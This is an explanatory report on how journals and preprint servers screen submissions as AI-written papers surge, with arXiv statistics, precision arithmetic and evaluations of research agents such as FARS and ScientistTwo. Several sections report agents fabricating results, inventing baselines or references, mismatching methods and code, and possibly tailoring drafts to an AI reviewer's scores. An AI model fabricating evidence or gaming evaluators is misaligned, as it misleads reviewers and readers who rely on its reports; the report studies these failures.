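# Screening AI-generated research for quality when submissions surge and quality signals are gamed

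## What does screening research involve, and how fast is the volume growing?

Screening is the step in scientific publishing where someone decides, with limited effort per item, which submissions get further attention. Preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before other experts have reviewed them), journals, conferences and research laboratories all screen because they receive more work than their experts can check in full. The labour of writing a paper used to limit the number of submissions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed much of that labour, and some AI systems now take a project from the first idea to a finished manuscript.

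Checking a paper has not become easier as quickly as writing one. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 scholarly publications and institutional records and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now the bottleneck, because text, revisions and even reviews can multiply quickly while someone still has to validate the evidence, judge whether the work is new and answer for the decision.

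### The basic terms

A research artifact is anything a research team submits for judgment, such as a paper, a proof, code, data, or experiment logs. Most venues require only a paper, so they judge a description of the research.

Soundness means that a paper's evidence and reasoning support its claims. If a team tests a sleeping pill on students in their twenties and concludes that it is safe for pensioners, their paper is unsound, even if every number in it is right. A paper can be sound without being important, for example if it carefully measures something that interests nobody.

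An expert can take hours or days to find out whether a paper is sound. A screener can instead judge it by a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for quality and takes seconds to check, such as length, fluent prose or a citation count. For example, an editor who gives a paper the benefit of the doubt because it has good English and a long reference list is relying on two proxies.

The remaining terms describe how well a screen works, and a worked case is the quickest way into them. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 400 are sound. The base rate, meaning the share of sound papers among all submissions before any screening, is 40 percent. The editors send 360 of the 400 sound papers on to reviewers, which gives a sensitivity (the share of sound papers that the screen lets through) of 90 percent. They also send on 120 of the 600 unsound ones, a false-pass rate of 20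 percent. The reviewers therefore receive 480 papers, and 360 of these are sound. That last share, 75 percent, is the precision of the screen. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-pass rate:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Because *b* appears in the formula, editors who screen with the same care can send reviewers a better or worse set of papers, depending on what is submitted. The table shows two ways submissions could double while sensitivity stays at 90 percent and the false-pass rate stays at 20 percent. All the numbers are invented.

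| | Starting point | Twice the papers, no more sound ones | Twice the papers, twice the sound ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sound papers among them | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Sound papers let through | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| Unsound papers let through | 120 | 320 | 240 |
| Papers for reviewers to read | 480 | 680 | 960 |
| Precision | 75% | 53% | 75% |

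If the extra papers are all unsound, nearly half of what reaches the reviewers is now unsound, even though screening is as accurate as before. To restore 75 percent precision, the editors would have to cut their false-pass rate from 20 percent to 7.5 percent. If the extra papers are as good as the old ones, precision stays the same and the only problem is having twice as many papers to read. A real journal seldom knows which situation it is in, because it would need to know how many of its submissions are sound, including the ones it rejected.

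### One paper on its way to a decision

Suppose two researchers report that their new training method cuts an image classifier's errors by 12 percent. The improvement is not real, because a bug in their code copied some of the test images into the training data without their knowledge.

Researchers first upload the paper to arXiv, the largest preprint server, which opened in 1991 and serves mainly physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Before the paper appears, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the field check that it has the form of a scholarly paper, contains original and substantive research of interest to the field, and is in the right subject category. They can move it to another category or decline it, but they don't peer review it or give authors feedback. A newcomer also needs an endorsement from an established author. According to Gault (2026), writing for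 the technology site 404 Media, that rule began in January 2026; until then an academic email address was enough.

A moderator judges a submission by its text, figures and references, and by the author's history with the server. Some submissions can be rejected on that evidence in a moment. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) recounts an example from Ralph Wijers, an Amsterdam astronomer with an editorial role at arXiv, of a four-page manuscript with fifty subsections, some with no text. Somebody still had to look at it. Other submissions are harder to judge. According to engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, AI tools could by about mid-2025 write technical text that was coherent enough to pass a casual glance but not necessarily good. The classifier paper is better than that, and a moderator can't detect the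 stray images from reading it, so it goes online.

The researchers then send it to a journal, where an editor reads the abstract, skims the rest and decides whether to look for reviewers. This desk check covers fit with the journal's subject, missing parts, copied passages and whether the result seems interesting enough. At a big AI conference, where thousands of papers arrive on one deadline, the organisers use this stage mostly to remove papers that break the rules on length, format or anonymity. A desk check can also cover the reference list. Vitomir Kovanovic, in an article that ScienceAlert (2026) republished, points out that current AI systems can look up every reference and leave the suspect ones for a person to check. An experienced editor can see more than formal faults. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, an economic model of peer review, assumes that editors can often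 pick out complicated work of low value at this stage. But the classifier paper also passes the desk check, because it cites real literature and addresses a live question, and the editor has seen no data and run no code.

A few specialists now read the paper closely. They can tell whether the comparison with older methods is fair, whether the statistics suit the data, whether somebody has done the same thing before, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. This is the first stage that seriously tests whether the work is sound, but the reviewers know the experiment only from the authors' description. If a reviewer asks how the team separated its training images from its test images, the authors will give a wrong answer that they believe is true. To find the mistake, somebody would have to open the code and trace the files. Reviewers rarely have time to do this, and they cannot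 do it at all if the authors have not supplied the code.

Achim's model separates review depth (how intense the scrutiny is) from verification load (how many reviewer hours it takes). A broad project with a dozen experiments can take more hours to review than a narrow one, even when the reviewers probe it less deeply. A tool that makes it easy to add experiments to a paper therefore increases the verification load.

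Finally, an editor (at a conference, an area chair) weighs the reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. The editor sees where the reviewers agree and how confident they sound, and can discount a lazy report. A fault that no reviewer noticed doesn't affect the decision. If the journal rejects the paper, the preprint stays online, and the authors can send the manuscript to another journal, where a new editor and new reviewers start over.

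Reviewers were growing scarce well before language models arrived. Achim cites figures from six journals in ecology and evolution, where about 56 percent of invitations led to a completed review in 2003 and 37 percent did in 2015. In more recent industry data from a large submission system, researchers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024, so an editor who wanted three reviewers had to invite about seven people in 2018 and about fourteen in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same years, so the number of acceptances would have stayed roughly the same. These figures are compatible with reviewers doing about as much work as before while editors ask for far more. Achim cautions that the acceptance rate alone does not measure capacity, which also depends on the number of people in the reviewer pool.

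### How much is arriving

The best public record of the growth comes from arXiv. The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on its blog. *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026), a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, gives 26,646 for September 2025. The September figure grew by a little under 10 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, then by 30 percent in the next year and 51 percent in the year after that. October 2026 set another record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Judging by the title, arXiv had by then begun to limit how many papers each author may submit.

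The September papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions. Xataka puts the number of volunteer moderators at 150 to 300. If they had split the month's papers evenly, each would have had about 135 to 270 to look at, in addition to their regular jobs. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait for days or weeks.

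Comparing single months can exaggerate growth, and totals for longer periods show a slower rise. Achim gives 248,823 submissions to arXiv in 2024 and 284,486 in 2025, a rise of 14.3 percent. Xataka counts 270,685 in the first nine months of 2026, 30 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Xataka does not give a source for its count, but the count is roughly consistent with the annual totals. Subtracting arXiv's own figure for September leaves an average of about 28,800 a month from January to August, which September exceeded by 40 percent. The season does not explain the jump, since September 2024 was slightly below that year's average. The doubling in two years is real, but much of it happened very recently, and two record months are weak evidence of a trend.

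arXiv's running total of submissions seems to leave out the papers that moderators declined. Its public page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), showed a total of 2,980,812 on 12 March 2026. That number plus the 2,431 articles that arXiv took over from elsewhere equals exactly the number of articles available to readers. If the monthly figures come from the same counter, moderators handled more papers than those figures show, and the gap will have widened if they now decline a larger share.

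Other counts overstate growth. Early in 2026 the mathematician Peter Woit searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,137 for January, against 659 a year before. A reader then pointed out that the search had sorted papers by the date of their latest revision, so older papers revised in January 2026 were counted in that month's total. Such revisions inflated the 2026 figure far more than the 2025 one. When Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, repeated the search by date of first submission, January had gone from 544 to 617, a rise of 13 percent instead of 73 percent. That is still well above the field's earlier growth, but a claim that some field has doubled its output in a year is hard to judge without knowing which date the search used.

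Growth is very uneven between subjects. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in two years, while submissions to the other sections doubled. Gault reports sixfold growth for computer science as a whole, which is much less plausible. Total submissions rose by a factor of 1.96, so computer science could have grown sixfold only if it made up at most a third of arXiv in 2024, and even a third would require every other subject to have since stopped submitting. If cs.AI did grow sixfold, the same total implies that the remaining sections grew by somewhat less than double. Moderators in different subjects are evidently facing different increases, and the physicists Woit describes had seen only a modest rise by February 2026.

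Submissions are also rising at smaller servers and commercial publishers. engrXiv posted nearly 1,200 preprints in 2025, against about 640 in 2024. In the company figures that Achim collects, Elsevier went from 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and Springer Nature's submissions grew by more than 30 percent to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4 to 6 percent a year over much of the twentieth century. The publishers' totals count a manuscript again each time it goes to another journal, so some of the rise could come from authors resubmitting the same papers more often. Editors still have to do a desk check on each submission.

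### How much of the growth did AI cause?

Boboris writes that advanced AI tools are helping to drive the increase, and that submissions per author per month are rising sharply across open repositories. The rise per author supports the claim about AI, because more authors alone would not produce it. Still, the attribution to AI is the judgment of people who see the papers come in, and it does not include an estimate of AI's share. engrXiv attributes its own growth to a dramatic increase in AI-generated spam and to more people having heard of the server.

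If arXiv had kept growing after September 2024 at its average pace over the previous eight years, it would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more than that, nearly two fifths of the month's total. By this crude estimate, AI accounts for at most those extra papers. Its actual effect could be larger, because researchers were already using ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and the old trend may include some of that effect. It could also be smaller, because something other than AI may have added to the surplus.

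Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) compared individual researchers before and after adopting a language model. In Achim's summary, they estimated that manuscript output rises by between 24 and 89 percent after adoption, depending on the field and the researcher. They also found that polished writing no longer signals a paper's prospects the way it did.

But a before-and-after comparison can show a rise in output even where AI has no effect. Nobody records when a researcher first uses a language model, so a study of this kind typically has to infer the date from the first paper whose text looks machine-assisted. For example, a researcher who never uses AI might post a paper in one month out of four. If a detector flags one of her papers by mistake, the study records that month as the month of adoption. That month necessarily contains a paper, so over the six months that begin with it, she will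 post an average of 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25 papers, compared with 1.5 at her usual rate. The study would show a 50 percent increase in output even though her usual rate had not changed.

Leaving out the month of the flagged paper removes most of this error, but a subtler one remains. Researchers in a busy stretch write more papers, and each paper is another chance of being flagged, so the supposed adoption tends to fall when output is rising anyway. Comparing them with researchers who never adopted AI does not fully solve the problem, because the two groups may already have been on different trends. This weakens one piece of evidence for the size of AI's effect on output, but it does not show that AI has no effect. The range of 24 to 89 percent is better read as an association than as an effect of AI.

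Even if the estimates are right, they do not easily explain the growth at arXiv. Submissions in September 2026 were about 63 percent above the old trend. At the top estimate, an 89 percent rise in output per adopter, authors responsible for about 70 percent of papers would have had to adopt the tools within those two years to produce that increase. At the bottom estimate, even universal adoption would not be enough. Newer tools may well have a larger effect than those in use when Kusumegi and colleagues did their study. A before-and-after comparison also misses people who had no earlier papers. RMF24 describes people from outside academic research who now generate mathematics papers, some with correct solutions to hard problems, and post them on arXiv. A newcomer's first paper adds to the volume without raising anyone's measured productivity.

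Measures of AI use and time savings do not show how much AI has increased the number of papers. ScienceAlert mentions an estimate that about one in eight biomedical papers now contains AI-generated text, but many of those papers would have been written anyway. Time savings do not translate directly into more papers either. In a survey that Achim cites, 46 percent of the scientists who said that AI saved them time also said that they spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Wang and colleagues conclude that showing what AI systems can do, or that papers have become easier to produce, does not establish that AI caused a rise in submissions.

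Screeners need to know how the base rate has changed more than why, and the most direct evidence comes from a single journal. Gartenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how submissions and peer reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. ScienceAlert reports that they found a dramatic rise in the number of papers and a drop in quality, and that they blame the combination of current AI tools and the old pressure to publish, which they see as pushing the system towards "more rather than better research". Because the study is observational, it cannot rule out that something else changed at the journal, or in management research, over the same years. Results from one journal in one discipline are also weak evidence about mathematics or machine learning.

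Even so, the drop in quality should worry editors more than the rise in numbers. arXiv's staff describe a similar problem, though they don't measure it. They report thin papers of narrow scope, single studies split into several papers, and dense manuscripts written by AI. If those descriptions hold generally, venues are in the middle column of the table above, where reviewers get more to read and less of it is sound. If AI is mainly helping competent researchers finish more work, venues are in the right-hand column and need more reviewers, but not necessarily a stricter screen.

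## How good are papers written entirely by AI systems?

An editor cannot tell from a rise in submissions how many of the new papers are sound. One way to find out is to have experts judge papers that AI systems wrote without human help. Most developers of research agents (AI systems that carry out several steps of research on their own, up to a finished paper) have released only a few chosen examples, and nobody can work out a failure rate from those. The main exception is Analemma, which published every paper that its Fully Automated Research System (FARS) completed in its first public run.

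### FARS and its reviewers

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run of an AI system produced 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. The run cost about $186,000 in computing, or about $1,120 per paper. The developers gave the system nine starting topics and let it go beyond them, which 94 of the papers did.

FARS works in four stages. One group of agents searches the literature and drafts a proposal around a single hypothesis. Another agent accepts the proposal, rejects it or sends it back for revision. After repeated failures the system takes the best draft it has, so a weak idea can still go forward. A planning agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, and another agent writes and runs the code for each in turn. The writing agents link each central claim to a recorded result before they draft the text. The papers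 are short by design, and the system writes one even when the hypothesis fails its test.

To judge the results, Analemma put out an open call for reviewers. It received 583 applications and selected 88 people, mostly doctoral students, all of whom had reviewed before. Of these, 55 submitted at least one review, for a total of 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. They used a form modelled on that of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, with overall ratings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and an acceptance threshold of 6. Analemma told them not to mark a paper down for being short, and to count the rigorous refutation of a sensible hypothesis as a full contribution.

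These reviewers also had each paper's code, experiment logs and raw output, and Analemma required them to check the paper's claims against those files. Someone with these files could have found the stray test images in the classifier paper described earlier.

### What the reviewers thought

The mean rating was 3.17. About half of the ratings were 0 or 2, 31.2 percent were 4, 17.7 percent were 6, and none were 8 or 10. When Tang and colleagues averaged the ratings for each paper, 16 of the 140 papers (11.4 percent) reached the threshold.

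That last figure is probably too high. No rating exceeded 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6, which is much more likely with one reviewer than with three. Of the 16 papers that reached the threshold, 14 had a single reviewer. Only 2 of the 95 papers with two or more reviews reached it.

Even those two papers could have done well by luck. The 95 papers received 237 reviews, about 36 of which gave a 6. If those 6s had been distributed at random, about one paper would have received only 6s. Reviewers also agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. The highest and lowest ratings of the same paper differed by 2.00 points on average, compared with about 2.3 for ratings drawn at random from all the reviews. Tang and colleagues point out that reviewers at large machine-learning conferences disagree to a similar degree. Such noise can also hide good work,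 and 2 in 95 is a strict measure because one reviewer's 8 can make up for another's 4 at a real conference. A top conference would probably have accepted at most about one FARS paper in ten, and perhaps far fewer.

The reviewers also scored FARS's papers from 1 to 4 on three separate qualities. The mean scores were 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution (how much the paper adds to what is known). Contribution correlated most strongly with the overall rating (0.74), while presentation, the highest-scoring quality, correlated least (0.45). The most common complaint was about the experiments, which 92.9 percent of reviews criticised, including every review that gave a 6. Reviewers often objected that the agents had used too few datasets or had no reason to expect the result to hold elsewhere.

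The panel has several weaknesses. The developer chose it, and two of its members, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, also co-authored the FARS paper. Reviewers picked which papers to review and knew that an AI system had written them. They reported using a language model in about three quarters of the reviews, mainly to polish or summarise text. The most serious weakness is that the panel read no papers by people. Without ratings from the same reviewers, using the same form, for typical preprints by human teams, the results can't show that FARS papers are worse than the ordinary submissions that screeners already receive.

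### The integrity audit

AI-written papers can contain faults that reviewers don't usually look for, such as references to papers that don't exist. Analemma therefore asked its reviewers to check for eight kinds of problem:

- invented or misused references
- results that contradict the logs or that nobody can trace to them
- false claims of novelty
- methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code
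- errors in mathematics or logic
- contradictions within the paper
- experiments designed in a way that biases the outcome
- empty or overconfident language

Reviewers were supposed to record a violation only for something deceptive or contradicted by the files, and to treat ordinary weak methods as a weakness. They recorded violations in 47 of the 282 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers (27.9 percent). They mentioned at least one of the eight problems much more often, in 44 percent of reviews. They recorded a violation for 20 of the 22 mentions of an invented method or baseline, and for 16 of the 21 mentions of fabricated results.

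Reviewers who gave higher ratings recorded violations less often. They recorded one in 43.5 percent of the reviews that gave a 0, 22.3 percent of those that gave a 2, 10.2 percent of those that gave a 4, and 2.0 percent (one review out of 50) of those that gave a 6. The same person recorded the violation and chose the rating, and anyone who finds a made-up result will give a low rating. The pattern would therefore appear even if invented results were equally common in all the papers and some reviewers had missed them, so it is weak evidence that the best papers are also the honest ones.

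There is some sign that reviewers missed violations. They recorded 47 across 39 papers, so at most eight papers can have received one from more than one reviewer. Some of the others had only one reviewer, but in many cases a second or third reviewer must have looked at a flagged paper and recorded nothing. For example, a paper on choosing attention layers in language models received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one of its reviewers raised integrity concerns after looking at the files.

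### An automated reviewer reads the same papers

Tang and colleagues also ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free AI system that reviews and scores manuscripts. They did the same with the public papers of six earlier research agents, and compared the results with the human ratings of FARS.

| System | Reviewer | Papers | Mean rating | Share rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
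| The AI Scientist | Automated | 71 | 2.29 | 0% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Automated | 3 | 2.40 | 0% |
| CycleResearcher | Automated | 6 | 2.78 | 0% |
| AutoResearchClaw | Automated | 7 | 3.19 | 0% |
| ScientistOne | Automated | 20 | 4.00 | 0% |
| DeepScientist | Automated | 3 | 4.13 | 0% |
| FARS | Automated | 165 | 5.00 | 1.8% |
| FARS | Human | 140 | 3.23 | 11.4% |

The automated reviewer scored papers almost 1.8 points higher on average than the human panel did, but it put only 3 papers at the threshold, compared with the panel's 16, because its scores bunch together. Pal and Mueller (2026) found in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that 75.7 percent of the automated reviewer's scores for the first 103 FARS papers were between 5.0 and 6.0. A venue that rejected everything below 6 would therefore reject nearly all of FARS's papers, while one that set the bar at 5 would accept most of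 them. The human scale had no 5, so reviewers had to place a borderline paper on one side or the other.

The table compares averages, so it does not show whether the automated reviewer and the human panel preferred the same papers. It is also poor evidence about the smaller systems. Four of them contribute seven papers or fewer, and their developers chose which papers to release. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the project behind one of these four, The AI Scientist-v2, got one of three papers past the reviewers of a conference workshop.

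### Harder questions, stricter judges

FARS could choose its own questions, including small ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the central question of each paper that two teams had under submission to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Members of the original teams, who had spent months on the same problems, later graded what the agent produced. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

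One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model for tables no longer resemble its training data. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for running experiments. It did the engineering without help, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. The graders rejected both manuscripts, giving them a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

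The agent's first ideas were good, and both sets of graders recognised them as similar to their own early approaches. But it tested each idea on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped it after a poor result, and moved on to something less ambitious. In the second project it tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The grader called this a proof by example. Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

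*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which judges found a language model's research ideas more novel than those of researchers. The advantage disappeared when experts carried the ideas out.

The agent could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the graders later made. But they listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. These made the prose so guarded that one grader found it hard to tell what the agent had done. Both manuscripts also ran over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread. FARS, which has dedicated writing agents, did better on presentation than on anything else. Editors therefore can't rely on presentation to identify bad AI research.

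Two questions are a tiny sample, and the grades may have been harsh. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had answered the question in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, when they reran the second question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software, they saw much the same failures. They also found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive, so a screen that looks only for fabrication would let weak papers like these through.

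### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, asked for papers with an AI system as first author. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete and had three language models score the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48, or 19 percent of the complete submissions.

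The three AI reviewers gave very different average scores: 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the papers that people also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. A paper could reach the human stage with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others. No human expert scored the 174 papers that the models rejected, so it is unknown how many good papers this screen rejected.

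Most of these papers had human co-authors who did some of the work. Authors reported that AI had done at least 95 percent of the work at every stage, from hypothesis to writing, in 23.3 percent of submissions (about 59) and 14.9 percent of accepted papers (about 7). The acceptance rate for this group was around 12 percent, compared with 21 percent for the rest. The gap does not measure the value of human help, because authors reported their own use of AI, and those who left nearly everything to it may also have been less careful in general. An automated search failed to find at least one cited work in 56 percent of all the papers, though some of those works may exist.

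### Stronger results from newer agents

The most favourable recent results come from a Google system. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked their agent to beat the published methods on 107 problems from papers accepted at top machine-learning conferences. It succeeded on 86, with a median improvement of 7.7 percent, and wrote a paper about each success. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave these papers an average score of 5.7 and judged 72.1 percent of them acceptable. It gave 5.5 to a set of human papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, and 3.8 to four papers accepted at Agents4Science.

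Including the 21 problems on which the agent failed lowers the acceptance rate to 58 percent. The rate also isn't comparable with the 1.8 percent for FARS, because the two studies evidently used different cut-offs. With an average of 5.7 and the spread that Nam and colleagues report, a cut-off of 6 would pass roughly a third of the papers. The averages are easier to compare, and ScientistTwo's is 0.7 points higher than that of FARS. But ScientistTwo had two advantages that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked. Each problem came with a published method and usable code, and it had the clear target of improving performance on a benchmark.

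Nam and colleagues also report only the verdicts of AI reviewers, and ScientistTwo revises its drafts in response to one of them, ScholarPeer. On a subset of 49 papers, the first round of revision raised the acceptance rate with both ScholarPeer and the Stanford reviewer, which played no part in the revision. After the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. The first round seems to have made improvements that were not specific to ScholarPeer, but the second may have done little except tailor the papers to it. The integrity results call for the same caution. An automated audit of 50 papers found 11 in which the described method did not match the code. After Nam and colleagues added agents to correct such mismatches, the audit found none in 49 papers.

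In *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set AI agents open research problems from several sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports the results. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to the same 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, producing 135 papers. Only 21 passed the first of three gates, on research integrity, and none passed all three. The test is strict, because a paper fails a gate if it misses a single criterion that counts, and the criteria can include whether every number traces to a recorded output. The judge was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, whereas people recorded the violations found in 27.9 percent of FARS papers. The 84 percent failure rate at the first gate is therefore not comparable with that figure, but it shows that newer agents still leave faults that a thorough check of the files can find.

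### What base rate should a screener expect?

None of these samples directly measures the share of fully AI-written papers that are sound. Conference reviewers also judge importance, so a sound paper can fail because it adds too little. For FARS, the share of sound papers is probably between the 11 percent that reached the threshold and the 72 percent that had no reported integrity violation. Nearly all the FARS papers drew complaints about their evidence, which suggests a figure towards the lower end.

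If 30 percent of papers written entirely by AI are sound, a venue that received only such papers would have a precision of 66 percent, given the sensitivity of 90 percent and false-pass rate of 20 percent used earlier. If only 11.4 percent are sound, precision falls to 37 percent. Real venues receive a mixture of AI and human papers. If the journal with 1,000 submissions, 400 of them sound, received 250 more papers at the lower rate, its base rate would fall from 40 to 34 percent and its precision from 75 to 70 percent. If it received 1,000 more, precision would fall to 61 percent. The damage depends at least as much on how many AI papers arrive as on how bad they are, and no venue has a reliable count. These calculations also assume that editors spot unsound AI papers as well as unsound human ones, which is doubtful because systems like FARS are best at presentation.

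The people who run the agents also affect the rate, because they decide what to submit. Analemma sent only three of its 166 papers to arXiv, each after a short human check. At $1,120 per paper and a success rate of 11.4 percent, an operator who wanted to submit only papers that met the threshold would pay about $9,800 in computing for each, and would also have to identify them. An operator who submits everything leaves that work to the venue.

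Any estimate will also go out of date quickly. Average scores from the same automated reviewer rose from 2.29 for The AI Scientist (2024) to 5.00 for FARS, whose run began in February 2026, and 5.7 for ScientistTwo, which followed in September. Part of that rise may come from agents learning to score well with AI reviewers, and part from better planning software rather than better models. Still, Kirgis and colleagues found that literature reviews and writing improved when they let the same model reason for longer, so a stronger model would probably help too. Quality will also vary by subject. Most of the evidence here comes from machine learning, whereas the correct AI-written solutions that RMF24 reported were in mathematics.

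Better models won't necessarily make screening easier. Precision rises if they make sound papers more common, but they may also make the remaining unsound papers harder to recognise, which would raise the false-pass rate and lower precision. To measure its own precision, a venue would have to check a random sample of its submissions in full, including code and data, and repeat the check as models change.

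## Why do the usual signs of quality fail when papers are cheap to produce?

When papers are easy to produce, a venue's screening can become less precise in two ways. The share of sound papers among the submissions can fall, and authors can more easily make unsound papers look better. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to know how much each can lower precision.

### Volume and gaming in one example

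Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 200 are sound, and its screen passes 80 percent of the sound papers and 10 percent of the unsound ones. Reviewers then receive 160 sound papers and 80 unsound ones, so two thirds of what they read is sound.

Then 4,000 more papers arrive, and only 5 percent of them are sound. The screen's error rates stay the same, but its precision drops to 41 percent. Now suppose the added papers also involve proxy gaming, which raises a proxy without a matching rise in quality. If this increases the false-pass rate on those papers from 10 to 40 percent, precision drops to 17 percent.

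| | Before | 4,000 more papers | 4,000 more papers, with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sound papers among them | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Sound papers let through | 160 | 320 | 320 |
| Unsound papers let through | 80 | 460 | 1,600 |
| Papers for reviewers to read | 240 | 780 | 1,920 |
| Precision | 67% | 41% | 17% |
| Sound papers reviewed, if reviewers can read only 240 | 160 | 98 | 40 |

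The last row assumes the journal picks 240 papers at random from those that pass. The number of sound papers submitted has doubled, but the number of them reviewed has fallen by three quarters.

Odds make it easier to see what has changed. With *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-pass rate:

odds that a passed paper is sound = odds that a submitted paper is sound × *s*/*f*

The odds that a submission is sound are initially 200 to 800, or 0.25. The screen multiplies these odds by 8, so two sound papers pass for every unsound one. The added papers lower the odds among submissions to 0.087 without changing the multiplier. Gaming affects only the multiplier, which it cuts from 8 to 2 for the added papers. If the multiplier fell to 1, the screen would be no better than choosing papers at random.

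Editors can respond to a lower base rate with a stricter version of the same screen. That may not help against gaming, because authors have improved exactly the feature that editors examine, so editors need to look at something else. Gaming also does harm without any extra papers. If 40 percent of the unsound papers among the original 1,000 had passed, precision would have been 33 percent.

Even good papers cause trouble if there are too many of them. *Tenure Under Pressure* (Jiang, 2025) simulates 30,000 business-school researchers who submit to 100 journals over the six years before a tenure decision, without modeling the quality of their papers. In the simulation, top journals desk-reject 70 percent of papers, and researchers immediately send the rejected ones to another journal of the same rank, so a single manuscript can need several desk checks. When AI increases submissions but journal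 capacity stays the same, acceptance rates fall sharply. Researchers who adopt AI early gain at first, and those still working towards tenure suffer most.

### Why cost used to separate authors

Editors could once rely on proxies for quality partly because weak authors found them hard to produce. Ma (2026) writes in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, so the effort required served as a rough filter.

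Michael Spence described costly signalling in 1973, using the job market as his example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is but can see how much education she has. Education helps the employer judge ability only if less able people find it harder to get, no matter how hard it is to get overall.

Suppose a journal accepts every paper of standard scope, and acceptance is worth 10 units of effort to any author. Writing such a paper takes a strong author 4 units and a weak author 12. The strong author gains 6 by submitting, while the weak author would lose 2, so only the strong author submits. The editor can therefore treat a finished paper as a sign of a strong author. If AI cuts the effort to 2 and 5, both authors gain from submitting, and the editor can no longer tell them apart by whether they produced a paper.

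The editor could respond by asking for more work, such as extra experiments. If effort rises in proportion to scope, a paper of just over twice the standard scope takes the weak author slightly more than 10 units of effort, so she again does not submit. The strong author spends slightly more than 4 and gains almost 6, about what she gained before AI. All the labour that AI saved her goes into the extra scope, and her reviewers have twice as much to read. If AI halves the effort again, the editor has to ask for more than four times the standard scope.

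This works only while the two authors' costs still differ with AI. If AI had cut both costs to 2, any requirement that shut out the weak author would have shut out the strong one too. Better checking tools could relieve the reviewers, but Ma doubts that these will keep pace with writing tools. A better writing tool lets one person produce many more papers, and somebody then has to run the checking tool on each of them.

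### The verification bottleneck

The example leaves out both the value of extra scope and reviewers' willingness to work. Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* includes both. In this model, each researcher has a type, which is her private knowledge of her project's quality or promise, and she chooses the project's scope. A broader project is potentially more valuable but usually takes longer to check. The editor can see the scope without effort and announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine projects of each scope. Scope and review depth largely determine the verification load in reviewer hours.

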